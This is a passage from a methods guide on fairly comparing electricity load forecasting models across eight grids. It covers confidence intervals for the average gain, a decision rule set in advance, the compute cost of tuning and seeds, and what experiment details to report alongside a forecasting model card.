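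Suppose the ratios are 0.90, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05. Their geometric mean is 0.975, a gain of 2.5%. A t-interval for the average logarithm, which allows for the small number of grids, runs from a loss of 1.6% to a gain of 6.4%. (A bootstrap would give a narrower interval, but with only eight values it tends to understate the uncertainty.) The rule for the conclusion is also part of the plan:

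| 95% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely above 2% | The network is worth its extra cost |
| Entirely below 2% | The network is not worth its extra cost |
| Includes 2% | The test has not settled the question |

The example falls into the last row. The same calculation shows that, with eight grids and gains that vary this much between them, the measured average would have to reach about 6% before the whole interval was above 2%. A researcher can calculate the same spread on the validation year and, if it is too large, look for more grids before opening the test data.

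A single grid operator can apply a Diebold-Mariano test to its own 52 weekly differences from the same forecasts. The result may differ from the average, and it is more relevant to that operator.

### The cost and what to cut first

Three learned methods, two input sets, eight grids and 40 trials make 3 × 2 × 8 × 40 = 1,920 tuning runs. Five final seeds add 3 × 2 × 8 × 5 = 240 more runs. The regression gives the same result with every seed, so 64 of those 240 runs are unnecessary.

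However, the number of runs is a poor guide to total computing time. In the tests by Shchur and colleagues, TFT typically took 829 seconds for every 100 series, CatBoost (another program for boosted trees) took 30 seconds, and Chronos-2 took less than one second. The run times in the table are assumptions based on a similar ratio, with 20 minutes for the network, 45 seconds for the trees and 5 seconds for the regression.

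| Method | Tuning runs | Final runs | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 640 | 80 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 640 | 80 | 9 |
| Network | 640 | 80 | 240 |
| Total | 1,920 | 240 | 250 |

The network accounts for 96% of the time, so giving the regression fewer trials would weaken the baseline and save almost nothing.

When money is short, the first thing to cut is the network without weather forecasts. This saves 120 hours, nearly half the total, and doesn't affect the main claim. The researcher can still run the regression with and without the weather forecasts, and run the network with them. Those three errors are enough to split the gap into a part due to information and a part due to the method, though not to make the split in the opposite order. The hours saved would cover seven more grids, and with 15 grids the measured gain would need to reach about 4.6% instead of 6%.

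The next thing to cut is the number of trials. If the network's expected best validation error has stopped falling after 20 trials, the other 20 add little.

Using fewer seeds saves very little time, because nearly all the time goes into tuning. It also reduces precision only slightly if, for example, the true gains on different grids have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points and retraining on the same grid changes the gain by 1 point.

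| Grids | Seeds | Standard error of the average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 5 | 1.74 points |
| 8 | 1 | 1.77 points |
| 4 | 5 | 2.46 points |

A single seed would still be a mistake, because one failed run could ruin the result on a grid and nobody would know whether that run was typical. Three seeds are a sensible minimum. A study that has to be scaled down should reduce the number of grids last.

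### What to report

Moretti and colleagues call their proposed standard form a forecasting model card. It records the size of the input window, how missing values are treated, and whether the model can forecast a series that was absent from training. It also covers which parameters all series share, how the developers scaled the data, which covariates they used, how the model processes time and relations between series, and how its computing needs grow with the length and number of series. For TFT in the electricity design, the card would list weather forecasts and holidays among the network's inputs.

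The card has no field for seeds or tuning. That is understandable, since it describes an architecture and not an experiment, and Moretti and colleagues do give the standard deviation over three seeds in their own results. They also call for statistical comparisons. But a reader who has only the card can't tell whether a score is the average of five runs or the best of fifty. A second form could cover the experiment:

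| Missing information | Entry for the network in the electricity design |
| --- | --- |
| Tuning budget | 40 trials per grid and input set, with the range searched for every setting |
| Selection rule | Lowest validation MAE |
| Runs | Five seeds, all five scores, and the number of restarts |
| Score reported | Average of single runs, not the best run or an ensemble |
| Refitting | None during the test year |
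| Uncertainty | 95% interval over eight grids |
| Computing time | 240 hours, against 1 hour for the regression |

For a foundation model, the form also needs the release date and any known overlap between its pretraining data and the test series.

Some papers already publish part of this. *AnchorMTS* (2026), which presents a long-term forecasting model, reports a minimum of 6, a median of 6 and a maximum of 24 training configurations evaluated per combination of dataset and horizon. The maximum is higher because 11 of the 24 combinations had an extra round of tuning. An average alone would not show that some results had four times as much tuning as others. Readers need the same three numbers for every baseline.

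The researcher should also publish the error for every grid, method, input set and seed, along with the weekly forecasts. Anyone who prefers the median to the mean, or cares about only one of the eight grids, can then redo the comparison without training any models.
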